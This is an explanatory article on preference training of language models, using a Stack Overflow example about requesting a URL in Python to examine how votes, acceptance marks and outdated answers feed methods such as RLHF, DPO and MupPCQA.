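# Training language models on users' preferences when users disagree about the same answers and some answers are out of date

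## Preference training and questions with several answers

Preference training adjusts a language model, after it has learned to predict text, so that it gives the kind of answer people favour. It relies on preference signals, which are votes, ratings, choices between two answers, or any other recorded signs that someone favours an answer. Developers of chat assistants often pay people to produce these signals, while question-and-answer sites for programmers collect them as a by-product. On Stack Overflow, the best known of these sites, anybody can answer a question, other users vote on the answers, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted, meaning that it helped.

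The accepted answer may not be the one with the most votes. *Multi-perspective Preference Alignment of LLMs for Programming-Community Question Answering* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method for this situation, MupPCQA, and illustrates it with the question "How do I request a url in Python?", showing three of the question's nine candidate answers.

| Candidate answer | Votes | Accepted | Code |
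|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | 745 | no | `urllib.request`, part of Python 3 |
| Python 2 answer | 586 | yes | `urllib.urlopen`, which works only in Python 2 |
| `requests` answer | 12 | no | `requests`, a library that users install separately |

All three pieces of code are meant to fetch a web page. Python 3, which replaced Python 2, moved the function that the accepted answer calls, so the accepted code fails in Python 3. The example is an illustration and probably not a faithful copy of a real page, since one answer is dated almost six years before the question. *Aligning LLMs through Multi-perspective User Preference Ranking-based Feedback for Programming Question Answering* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same example for ALMupQA, the forerunner of MupPCQA. About 45% of the 596,613 mostly Python-related questions in the MupPCQA data had at least two answers.

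It is unclear which answer a model should learn to give. The person who asked had the actual problem and chose the Python 2 answer, but more voters liked the Python 3 answer. The `requests` answer has almost no votes, yet the example model, before any preference training, responded with a step-by-step guide to `requests`. A programmer maintaining an old Python 2 system still has good reason to want the accepted answer.

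### Copying one answer

The simplest policy is to pick one answer and train the model to reproduce it. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole answer, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. Supervised fine-tuning is further training on given answers. For a target answer with $T$ tokens, it lowers the quantity

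$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the $t$-th. The sum is large when the model finds the target's tokens improbable, and each training step shifts the model's parameters to make them more probable.

MupPCQA starts with this step, using accepted answers with more than 100 votes as targets. Yang and colleagues call the step Preference Standardization, which is confusing because the step does not convert votes and ratings to a common scale.

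In the example, supervised fine-tuning on the accepted answer makes `urllib.urlopen` more probable, token by token. The formula doesn't include the Python 3 answer or its 159 extra votes. It also includes no examples of what to avoid, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the main differences between supervised fine-tuning and training on preferences.

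Fine-tuning on all nine answers would include the other eight, but the model would then learn to give each of them some of the time. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should learn that the misconception exists, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers. The paper also gives the example of a coding assistant, which has to recognise common programming mistakes in order to correct them but should write code that resembles the rarer good examples in its training data.

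### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people are predicted to prefer. The standard version has three stages and comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI used it to turn the text predictor GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT.

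InstructGPT was trained in three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts with example answers, many of them written by a team of about 40 contractors. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. These rankings were used to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$, as an estimate of how much people would prefer that answer. In the third stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more probable. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

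People supply choices and rankings, while the reward model has to supply numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

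Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.731, and a lead of two points gives 0.881. Training the reward model lowers the loss $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ on each recorded comparison, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the rejected one. It rises to 1.31 when the preferred answer scores one point lower, and the correction is stronger.

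The formula depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same question. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question changes no probability, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, so comparisons within each question cannot determine how a score of 2 on one question relates to a score of 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

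The third stage needs a brake. A reward model is reliable only for answers fairly similar to those it trained on, and a language model that chases its scores without limit will find strange answers that score well and please nobody. The objective therefore has two parts:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

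Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and the model's answers, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, normally the product of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model by averaging $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the starting model, even when moving further away would increase the reward.

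The best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. When opinion is split, a small $\beta$ can turn a modest lead in opinion into a much larger lead in the model's output. Suppose 56 people in 100 prefer the Python 3 answer to the Python 2 answer, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.24, and the starting model gave the two equally often. (The figure of 56 is the Python 3 answer's share of the two vote totals. Votes are not head-to-head choices, so it only sets the scale of the example.) With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives the two answers in the ratio 56 to 44. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the ratio is 92 to 8.

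Lambert describes RLHF as now just one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as a test of whether code runs. In the running example, such a check under Python 3 would rule out the accepted answer. It would not distinguish the Python 3 answer from the `requests` answer, since both work, so choosing between them would still depend on which one readers prefer.

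Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov and colleagues took the best possible solution described above and solved it for the score, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the question. That extra term is very hard to compute, but the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between answers to the same question, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can apply to the language model directly. With $s(y)$ standing for the part of the score that is left, which is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio, the loss is

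$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss compares how much each answer's probability has changed from the starting model, and it falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO is far easier to run than RLHF and became a standard tool for openly released models from late 2023, although Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still tends to give better results when a developer has the resources for it.

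### From pairs to lists

A question with nine answers offers more than one comparison. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings of any length by treating a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. If $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are the answers in ranked order, then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

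If the three answers in the table have scores of 2, 1 and 0, from top to bottom, the exponentials of those scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. The Python 3 answer comes first with probability 7.389/11.107 = 0.665. Of the remaining two, the Python 2 answer comes next with probability 2.718/3.718 = 0.731, which leaves the `requests` answer last. The order 1-2-3 therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486, while the reverse order has probability 0.024. The probabilities of the three orders that put the Python 3 answer ahead of the Python 2 answer add up to 0.731. Bradley–Terry gives the same probability for a one-point lead, so the two models agree about pairs.

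Training on lists, like training on pairs, minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability of the ranking that people gave. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a list version of DPO by replacing the score with the same ratio of probabilities. MupPCQA bases its own training loss on this list version.

In the ALMupQA paper, Yang and colleagues justify using lists by saying that pairs are not enough for a question with more than two answers. This claim is stronger than their case needs, because longer rankings can be split into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, but pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, their reward model overfitted (learned the training examples too closely) in a single pass through the data, so they had to keep each prompt's pairs together. A list model avoids this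 problem by treating each ranking as one observation.

Preference training with several answers per question requires a ranking of those answers. OpenAI hired contractors to rank them. Stack Overflow users don't rank all the answers to a question, so anyone training on the site's data has to construct a ranking from votes, acceptance marks and whatever other information is available.

### One scoring for everybody

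In every formula above, the score $r(x,y)$ depends on the question and the answer. It does not depend on who is asking or judging. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, call this the assumption of preference uniformity and write it as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \quad \text{for every user } u.$$

The left side is the probability that one particular user prefers the first answer, while the right side doesn't depend on the user. The assumption enters at the Bradley–Terry step, where a single $r$ generates everyone's choices. The reward model's training data preserve it, since each record contains a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer but doesn't identify the user who chose between them. The third stage of RLHF then optimises one $\pi(y\mid x)$ against that same $r$. DPO uses a ratio of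 probabilities in place of an explicit score, but this ratio doesn't depend on the user either. Plackett–Luce makes the same assumption by generating everyone's rankings from one set of scores. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) also locates the assumption at the Bradley–Terry step.

The formula still allows for disagreement, because when the first answer leads by one point, users choose the second 27 times in 100. But it treats those 27 choices as chance, as if every user were 73% likely to pick the first answer each time. The same figures would result if 73% of users always picked the first answer and 27% always picked the second. Records without user names cannot distinguish these two cases, which call for quite different models. Giving everyone the first answer is the better bet in the first case, but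 in the second it would reliably give more than a quarter of users the answer they do not want.

The approximation is probably not a bad one for some purposes. Li and colleagues say it may be reasonable for qualities such as factual accuracy and safety, but they doubt it holds for style. InstructGPT also provides some evidence for it. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices they had trained on, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people.

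Those contractors had passed a screening test that partly measured how often they agreed with the researchers, but any two of them still agreed on only about 73% of comparisons. Most comparisons had a label from only one contractor, to save money, which makes it hard to see where contractors disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues said that where people disagree, training towards the average preference may be the wrong aim.

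Some of the disagreement on a programming site has clear causes. A programmer on Python 2 and a programmer on Python 3 will always differ over how to request a URL, and both will be right. More detailed questions would remove some of this disagreement. For example, "How do I request a URL in Python 2?" has a less contested answer. Most askers leave such details out, perhaps because they do not know that they matter, and other differences, such as a taste for short answers or a reluctance to install extra libraries, would remain even if the questions were more careful. Pooled training, in which one model learns from everyone's preferences with no record of who held which, tends to settle such differences in favour of the larger group.

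When a single way of scoring these answers no longer fits, anyone training on them has three tasks. The first is to make the signals comparable, because 745 votes, one acceptance mark and a rating from another language model are in different units. The second is to reconcile the signals, or to keep them separate and serve different users differently. The third is to account for age, because the Python 2 answer still has its 586 votes and acceptance mark although its code fails on every current version of Python.

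## What votes and accepted answers reveal about preferences

Putting 745 votes and one acceptance mark on the same scale requires knowing what each records. The votes and the mark come from different people with different purposes, and neither directly compares two answers.

### What an acceptance mark records

Stack Exchange, the company that runs Stack Overflow and sister sites on other subjects, explained in a staff post that accepting an answer lets askers thank somebody who helped. The sites discourage thank-you messages because they clutter the page. Accepting an answer requires no expertise, and the asker can move the mark to another answer at any time.

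Acceptance is evidence that the asker preferred one answer to the others they had seen. It doesn't show how they would rank the rest or whether the choice was close. An answer that arrives later can be accepted only if the asker comes back to look, and askers often accept a very early answer. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) studied 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that the accepted answer typically arrived about four and a half hours after the question. Matthews (2014), in *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, found that an answer's timing predicts acceptance on Stack Overflow as strongly as structural features that people sometimes associate with quality. Burghardt and colleagues found that timing had little effect once they accounted for other features, including the answer's position on the page. The two findings may be compatible, since an early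 answer has longer to collect votes and move up the page.

A question with no accepted answer is even harder to interpret, because the asker may have found none of the answers helpful or may have left the site. Stack Overflow (2021) gives the example of an answer with almost 5,000 upvotes to a question whose asker had accepted no answer and had not visited the site since 2010.

### What a vote total records

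Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* defines an answer's score as its upvotes minus its downvotes. A user can vote once on each answer and may upvote several answers to the same question, so an upvote shows that the voter found the answer useful but doesn't rank it against the others. Downvoting an answer lowers the voter's reputation, the points that users earn when others approve of their posts. Users therefore probably disapprove of more answers than they downvote.

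Most readers never vote. Stack Overflow requires a small amount of reputation to vote, and when it logged all copying from its pages for two weeks in 2021, 86% of the 40.6 million copies came from people with no reputation, most of whom presumably had no account. The votes come from a more committed minority, whose needs may differ from those of the people who use the answers.

An answer's vote total also depends on how long and how prominently the site has displayed it. Burghardt and colleagues used records of 23 million votes from 2009 to 2014 to reconstruct the competing answers as they stood just before each vote or acceptance. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a choice from a weighted sum of features. An answer's place on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question had the two largest weights. The answerer's reputation and the readability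 of the text had little weight. The weights for place and word share grew with the number of answers and were larger for askers than for voters.

One explanation is that people faced with many answers stop reading and choose from the top. Good answers may also rise to the top and take up more room, and Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate the effects of quality from those of display. But an answer's word count, as opposed to its share of the page, had a slightly negative weight, so voters were probably not just rewarding thoroughness.

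Votes and acceptance also influence each other. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, even though the answer was no better. In those years acceptance also moved the answer to the top of the page. Votes, in turn, set the order of the remaining answers, and askers rely heavily on that order when deciding which answer to accept. An accepted answer that also has the most votes therefore has weaker support than two independent opinions would give it. *An Induced Multi-Relational Framework for Answer Selection in Community Question Answer Platforms* (2019) raises the same problem with using votes to predict acceptance, since the final total includes votes cast both before and after the asker's decision.

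### Votes without voters

Knowing who cast each vote would help to resolve this, but the public records omit it. Since 2009, Stack Exchange has regularly released everything its users contribute in a "data dump", which Stack Overflow's *Stack Exchange Creative Commons data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014) describes as anonymised. A typical entry in the dump's votes file, reproduced in *what is upvotes of users in database schema documentation*, gives a number for the vote, the post it concerns, the type of vote and the date, but not the voter. A separate file gives the number of upvotes each user has cast, but nothing in the dump connects these totals to the totals for each answer.

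In the running example, suppose nobody downvoted either of the two leading answers. The totals of 745 and 586 could come from 745 people, of whom 586 upvoted both answers and 159 upvoted only the Python 3 answer, so that nobody favours the Python 2 answer. The same totals could also come from 1,331 people who each upvoted exactly one of the two, in which case 44% favour the Python 2 answer. Among people who upvoted only one of the two, the share who chose the Python 3 answer could therefore be anything from 56% to 100%. The Bradley–Terry model is meant to estimate this kind of share, but the totals alone are not enough to determine it.

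The dump links each question to the account that asked it, and only that account can accept an answer, so the account behind each acceptance is known. Acceptance is the only clear choice between answers in these records that can be traced to a particular account.

### Why two people rank the same answers differently

Even if we knew who cast a vote, we would not know why. Two people can rank the answers about requesting a URL differently because they have different tastes, circumstances or knowledge, or because they judged the answers at different times.

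Differences in taste are the clearest example of conflicting preferences. Suppose two programmers both use Python 3 and know that the `urllib.request` code and the `requests` code both work. One finds `requests` more pleasant to use, while the other would rather not install anything extra. No further information would make them agree, so they differ purely in preference. Stack Overflow's records probably contain fewer of these disagreements than programmers' conversations do, because for years the site removed questions that were too subjective. Newer data may contain more, since Rutta (2026) reports in *What's new at Stack Overflow* that the site opened opinion-based questions to all users on 19 February 2026.

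A programmer on Python 2 and one on Python 3 favour different answers to the same question because their systems differ. A training set records this as a heterogeneous preference, but both users want code that runs, and they would swap answers if they swapped systems. A model needs to determine which version each person has. Averaging their votes would be a mistake because a compromise between the two answers would serve neither of them.

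Other differences come from a lack of knowledge or a mistake. A Python 3 user might upvote the Python 2 answer without running it, perhaps because it is marked as accepted, and regret the vote when the code fails. This user wants the same thing as the other Python 3 users but is wrong about which answer provides it. Both askers and voters make such mistakes. In *Unpinning the accepted answer from the top of the list of answers*, a discussion on the sister site for the typesetting system TeX, one user points to an accepted answer that is wrong because it relies on a command with well-known shortcomings. Another observes that some answers score highly because they are impressive, even though a different answer is more relevant to the question.

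The date of judging matters because the asker may have accepted the Python 2 answer when Python 2 was still the usual choice, and a voter may have approved the Python 3 answer years later. If they had judged on the same day, they might well have agreed. Time affects judgments by changing people's circumstances, as when they move to Python 3, or what there is to know, as when a better library appears, so it is not really a separate motive. But it is the only one of the four that the public data record directly, as the date of each vote, and some methods use these dates to give recent votes more weight.

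Each vote adds one point to an answer's total, whatever the voter's reason. A training method that treats every split in the votes as a matter of taste will learn some people's errors, and some outdated facts, as if they were tastes.

### How often acceptance and votes disagree

A user of the TeX site counted 8,958 questions in 2021 whose accepted answer did not have the highest score. Stack Exchange's staff post has comparable counts for Stack Overflow and Software Engineering, a smaller site about software design and working practices. The post is undated, but Stack Overflow had 5.4 million questions when it was written, compared with over 24 million in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026).

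| Site | Questions where another answer outscored the accepted one | Share of all questions | Share of questions with an accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 344,600 | 6.4% | 10.7% |
| TeX | 8,958 | 4% | not given |
| Software Engineering | 2,644 | not given | 16.5% |

Even the higher percentages understate the disagreement, because they include questions with only one answer, where votes and accepted answers cannot disagree. In the data that Burghardt and colleagues used, 10% of questions had no answer and 42% had exactly one, so about 53% of the answered questions had two or more. If the same proportion held for Stack Overflow's questions with an accepted answer, votes and accepted answers would disagree on about 20% of those with two or more answers.

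Most of these disagreements are slight. Another answer led the accepted one by ten points or more in only 12,933 Stack Overflow questions, or 0.4% of those with an accepted answer, so the gap of 159 votes in the running example is very unusual. A couple of extra voters could reverse a lead of a point or two. Some answers also lead only because they collected points before the accepted answer appeared. When the staff deducted those earlier points, the number of disagreements fell by 30%, to 239,804.

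The staff post concludes that readers agree with the asker in the vast majority of cases. The counts support this, although some of the agreement arose because the acceptance mark and the top position attracted votes. Burghardt and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between an answer's score and its acceptance. The correlation may be low partly because a mediocre answer to a popular question can easily outscore the accepted answer to an obscure one.

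Stack Overflow also gives a badge called Populist for particularly large disagreements. To earn it, an answer must have the highest score on its question and more than double the score of an accepted answer that has more than ten points. The Python 3 answer would not qualify because it would need more than 1,172 points. Rutta counts 21 users who earned the badge in February 2026 and explains that some of the winning answers take a different approach, while others replace solutions that changes in technology have made outdated. An answer can therefore earn the badge for at least two of the reasons above, and the badge alone doesn't show which one applies.

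Copying gives a rough indication of what readers who do not vote prefer. In two weeks of Stack Overflow data, 52.4% of copies from answers were from ones without an acceptance mark. Many questions have no accepted answer, so this figure doesn't show that half of the readers disagreed with the asker's choice. Accepted answers were copied about seven times each, compared with five for the others.

### The change in answer order in 2021

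For years Stack Overflow "pinned" the accepted answer above all the others, regardless of score, unless the asker had written it. This gave prominence to an answer that had presumably solved somebody's problem, but it also meant that most people read that answer first, even if it was wrong or out of date. According to the older staff post, Stack Exchange considered pinning for only 90 days, or unpinning answers with poor scores, but judged that too few questions had a serious gap in scores to justify another rule.

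In September 2021, Stack Exchange announced that Stack Overflow would order answers by score alone, as part of a project on outdated answers. The announcement cites the project's research as support but gives no figures and does not describe what the experiment measured. In the discussion that followed, one user took the experiment to show that askers are the people least qualified to know which answer is best. Another replied that it had not been designed to test the proposal they were discussing, which was to let acceptance break ties between answers with equal scores. The change is therefore weak evidence about whether votes or acceptance better indicates quality.

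Stack Exchange let each sister site decide whether to keep pinning accepted answers. According to a list that users compiled, 30 sites and discussion boards chose to stop and 11 chose to continue, although some of these decisions rested on a few dozen votes. The usual argument for ending pinning was weaker on sites where answers stay true. On the Parenting site, which favoured pinning by six to one, a user argued in *Stack Overflow has changed the way the answers are sorted* (2021) that the order matters little on sites without outdated answers, whereas a solution for version 2 of a program may fail in version 8. Users of the Puzzling site gave a similar reason. The person who posts a puzzle also tends to know the solution, so acceptance is a much better guide there than on sites where askers come for help.

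A better answer can also be slow to gain votes. A TeX user described a question about setting a dark theme in an editor. The asker had moved the acceptance mark to a newer answer, but six months later that answer was only tied for eighth place in votes, even though it was pinned.

In training data from Stack Overflow, a single answer's vote total can combine votes cast under two page layouts. Before September 2021, the answer the asker had accepted usually appeared first. Since then, the highest-scoring answer has appeared first, which probably helps the leading answer collect more votes.

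### Datasets built from these signals

Most research in this area starts from Stack Exchange's data dump. The company now asks anyone who downloads a file to affirm that they do not intend to use it to train language models. Volunteers also publish copies, and in the notes to Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) they warn that the company began inserting false data into its releases in June 2025, though they had found none in the December release.

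MupPCQA uses 270,716 items from the dump. Yang and colleagues represent each answer by its text, its number of votes and whether the asker accepted it, with no information about any user. The diverse users whose preferences they write about appear in the data only as one asker's choice and the crowd's vote totals for each question. A model can learn from this that the asker and the crowd disagree, but not that the crowd consists of a Python 2 group and a Python 3 group.

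*SE-PQA* (Kasela, Pasi and colleagues, 2023) links Stack Exchange users to their earlier posts, their reputation, their descriptions of themselves and the topic tags on their questions. The dataset covers 50 communities on subjects such as cooking, law and travel, and contains 1.1 million questions, 2.2 million answers and 588,688 users. Askers accepted an answer to 47% of the questions, so the dataset has 525,030 choices by identifiable accounts, but it still records votes only as totals.

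Kasela and colleagues tested whether information about the asker helps a search system find the accepted answer among about two million answers from all 50 communities. The system selected 100 possible answers by matching words, then reordered them with a language model. The personalised version added a simple score, roughly the share of the asker's topic tags that also appeared on questions the answerer had dealt with before. With the best language model, adding this score increased the share of questions for which the accepted answer came first from 41.7% to 44.0%.

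The improvement is statistically reliable, but it is not good evidence about taste. The system searched through answers to every question, so the tags may have helped it find the right subject or a knowledgeable answerer without helping it predict which of several answers to one question the asker would like. In separate tests on each of the 50 communities, where the subject varied less, the tags produced a statistically significant improvement in only 12. Most users also have little history to learn from. About 80% of those in SE-PQA had written no more than two posts, and a user whose first post is the question has no history at all.

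## Putting preference signals on a common scale

Vote totals depend on how many people visit a question, so totals from different questions are not directly comparable. The `requests` answer's 12 votes are few compared with 745, but 12 might be the highest total on the page for a question about a rarely used library. Ratings from different people have a similar problem, since one person's 8 may reflect no more enthusiasm than another's 6.

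Raw vote totals are enough to rank the answers to a single question. A common scale is needed to add different signals together, or to decide how much each question or person should count in training.

### Four ways to convert vote totals

Suppose the answers to a question have vote totals $v_1, v_2, \dots$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. An answer's z-score, $z_i$, is its distance from the mean in standard deviations. Min–max scaling instead sets the lowest total to 0 and the highest to 1, which gives each answer a score $u_i$:

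$$z_i = \frac{v_i - m}{s}, \qquad u_i = \frac{v_i - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}.$$

A third method takes logarithms, and a fourth keeps only the ranks. The table applies all four methods to the running example, treating the three answers as the full set. Their vote counts have a mean of 447.7 and a standard deviation of 314.8.

| Candidate answer | Votes | z-score | Min–max | Logarithm rule | Rank |
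|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | 745 | 0.94 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Python 2 answer (accepted) | 586 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 10 | 2 |
| `requests` answer | 12 | −1.38 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

Z-scores keep the relative sizes of the gaps within a question. The gap between the second and third answers is 3.6 times the gap between the first and second, both before and after the conversion. But z-scores don't show how many votes are behind those gaps. When a question has two answers with different totals, the z-scores are always 1 and −1, whether the totals are 745 and 586 or 3 and 2, so a lead of 1 counts as much as a lead of 159. About 91% of the questions with more than one answer in MupPCQA's source data have two to four answers, so the mean and standard deviation are usually calculated from very few numbers.

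Min–max scaling keeps and discards the same information, but its scale depends only on the highest and lowest totals. If nobody had posted the `requests` answer, the Python 2 answer would have the lowest total and its score would fall from 0.78 to 0, even though nobody had changed their mind about it.

The logarithm rule comes from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used Stack Exchange data to give reward models some preliminary training before fine-tuning them on smaller sets of preferences. An answer's score was

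$$\ell_i = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + v_i)\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the asker accepted the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with −1 for any answer whose total was negative. Each extra point represents roughly a doubling of votes, so acceptance is worth about as much as twice the votes. Unlike z-scores and min–max scaling, this rule keeps some information about popularity across questions, since a leading answer with 700 votes scores 9 and one with 12 votes scores 4. It discards most small differences, though rounding makes the cut-off uneven. Totals of 730 and 1,440 both become 10, while 745 and 586 become 10 and 9.

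In the running example, the bonus for acceptance raises the Python 2 answer's score from 9 to 10, tying it with the Python 3 answer. Askell and colleagues sampled only pairs of answers with different scores, so they would never pair these two. Their method would count the disagreement between the asker and the voters as a tie and use only the comparisons with the `requests` answer. They made 5.8 million training pairs this way. Since each pair recorded only which answer had the higher score, the scoring rule served mainly to order the answers and exclude pairs that were nearly tied.

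Keeping only ranks discards the gaps between scores, so a lead of 159 votes looks the same as a lead of 574. But ranks stay the same under any conversion that preserves order, so nobody has to decide which conversion is right. Askell and colleagues used this approach for Reddit comments, recording only which of two comments had more upvotes.

An artificial experiment in the same paper shows when a coarser signal can help. Askell and colleagues put 676 symbols in an arbitrary order, trained reward models on scrambled versions of that order, and then fine-tuned them on the original. Models that started from the most scrambled order learned more slowly than a model with no preliminary training. Models that had first learned only whether each symbol belonged to the better or worse half did about as well as those that started from a moderately scrambled order. A detailed ranking is therefore worth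 keeping only if the people who supplied it rank things much as the model's eventual users would.

### MupPCQA's three scores

MupPCQA and its forerunner ALMupQA give each answer three scores, which are meant to represent the asker, the other users and a language model. The vote score, for the other users, is the min–max score $u_i$ above. The bias score, for the asker, is

$$b_i = \frac{(v_i - v_a) - m}{s},$$

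where $v_a$ is the accepted answer's vote total. Yang and colleagues introduce it to measure the discrepancy between the accepted answer and the one that users like most. For the Python 3 answer it is (745 − 586 − 447.7)/314.8 = −0.92.

| Candidate answer | Votes | Bias score | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python 3 answer | 745 | −0.92 | 1 |
| Python 2 answer (accepted) | 586 | −1.42 | 0.78 |
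| `requests` answer | 12 | −3.25 | 0 |

The two scores put the answers in the same order, and they do so for every question. To prove this, take any two answers $i$ and $j$ to the same question and subtract their scores:

$$b_i - b_j = \frac{v_i - v_j}{s}, \qquad u_i - u_j = \frac{v_i - v_j}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}.$$

The accepted answer's votes and the mean cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Both denominators are positive unless all the answers have equal votes, in which case neither score is defined. Each difference therefore has the same sign as $v_i - v_j$, so the answer with more votes always has the higher bias score and vote score. Both scores increase linearly with votes and differ only in slope and intercept.

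The three viewpoints therefore yield at most two orderings, one by votes and one by the language model's score, and the asker's choice affects neither. If the asker had accepted the `requests` answer instead, the bias scores would be 0.91, 0.40 and −1.42, and the accepted answer would still rank last. By contrast, the bonus point in the logarithm rule can move an accepted answer above another answer.

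ALMupQA ranks answers by a weighted sum of the three scores. If the weights are positive, this ranking depends only on votes and the language model's score. MupPCQA keeps three separate rankings, so the vote order appears twice. The values of the bias scores still affect MupPCQA because its training loss multiplies by them.

### What the bias score does not measure

Yang and colleagues plotted the bias scores for 2,000 randomly chosen entries from their data. They reasoned that the score of the answer users favour will be near zero if its vote total is close to the accepted answer's. Most scores were far from zero, so they concluded that users and askers diverge significantly.

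The formula does not work that way. For the accepted answer itself, $v_i - v_a$ is zero, which leaves

$$b_a = -\frac{m}{s}.$$

This is minus the mean divided by the standard deviation, whichever answer the asker accepts. It can be near zero only if the average vote total is small compared with the spread. If the asker had agreed with the voters and accepted the Python 3 answer, the bias scores would have been −1.42, −1.93 and −3.75, which are further from zero, on the whole, than the scores for the actual disagreement. If two answers had 100 and 98 votes and the asker accepted the first, the scores would be −99 and −101, even though the asker and the voters agree and the vote totals are close.

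The bias score subtracts $m$ from the differences $v_i - v_a$, but their mean is $m - v_a$. Subtracting the correct mean would cancel out the accepted answer's votes and leave the ordinary z-score. Subtracting $m$ instead lowers all of a question's scores by $v_a/s$, so their distance from zero depends partly on how popular the accepted answer is. The plot is therefore not evidence of disagreement. Stack Exchange's staff measured disagreement directly by counting the questions on which another answer outscored the accepted one.

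### The language model's content score

The third score is supposed to measure the quality of an answer's text. In the ALMupQA paper, Yang and colleagues describe it as the product of the probabilities that a language model gives to the answer's tokens:

$$c_i = \prod_{t \in a_i} p(t).$$

Each token's probability is less than one, so every extra token makes the product smaller. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a 20-token answer scores 0.12 and a 100-token answer scores 0.00003. Even at 0.8 per token, a 20-token answer scores more than 400 times as high as that 100-token answer. Ranking by this score would mostly rank answers by how short they are, which would put answers that explain their code at a disadvantage. Averaging the log probabilities, as the supervised fine-tuning loss does, would remove this penalty on length.

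The content scores that Yang and colleagues plot in the MupPCQA paper do not fit the formula. The formula multiplies probabilities, so its results must lie between 0 and 1, but the plot's axis runs from about −4 to 10. On that axis, true products would form a flat line just above zero, whereas they remark that the scores do not cluster.

The likely explanation is in the footnotes, which name the scoring models. ALMupQA and MupPCQA use different reward models, both from the open-source project OpenAssistant. A reward model's score for an answer can be negative or well above one. If training used these scores too, the bias towards short answers described above would not arise. The score would then be a prediction of what people prefer, learned from preference signals collected elsewhere, and not really a separate language-model viewpoint.

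### The first stage, called Preference Standardization

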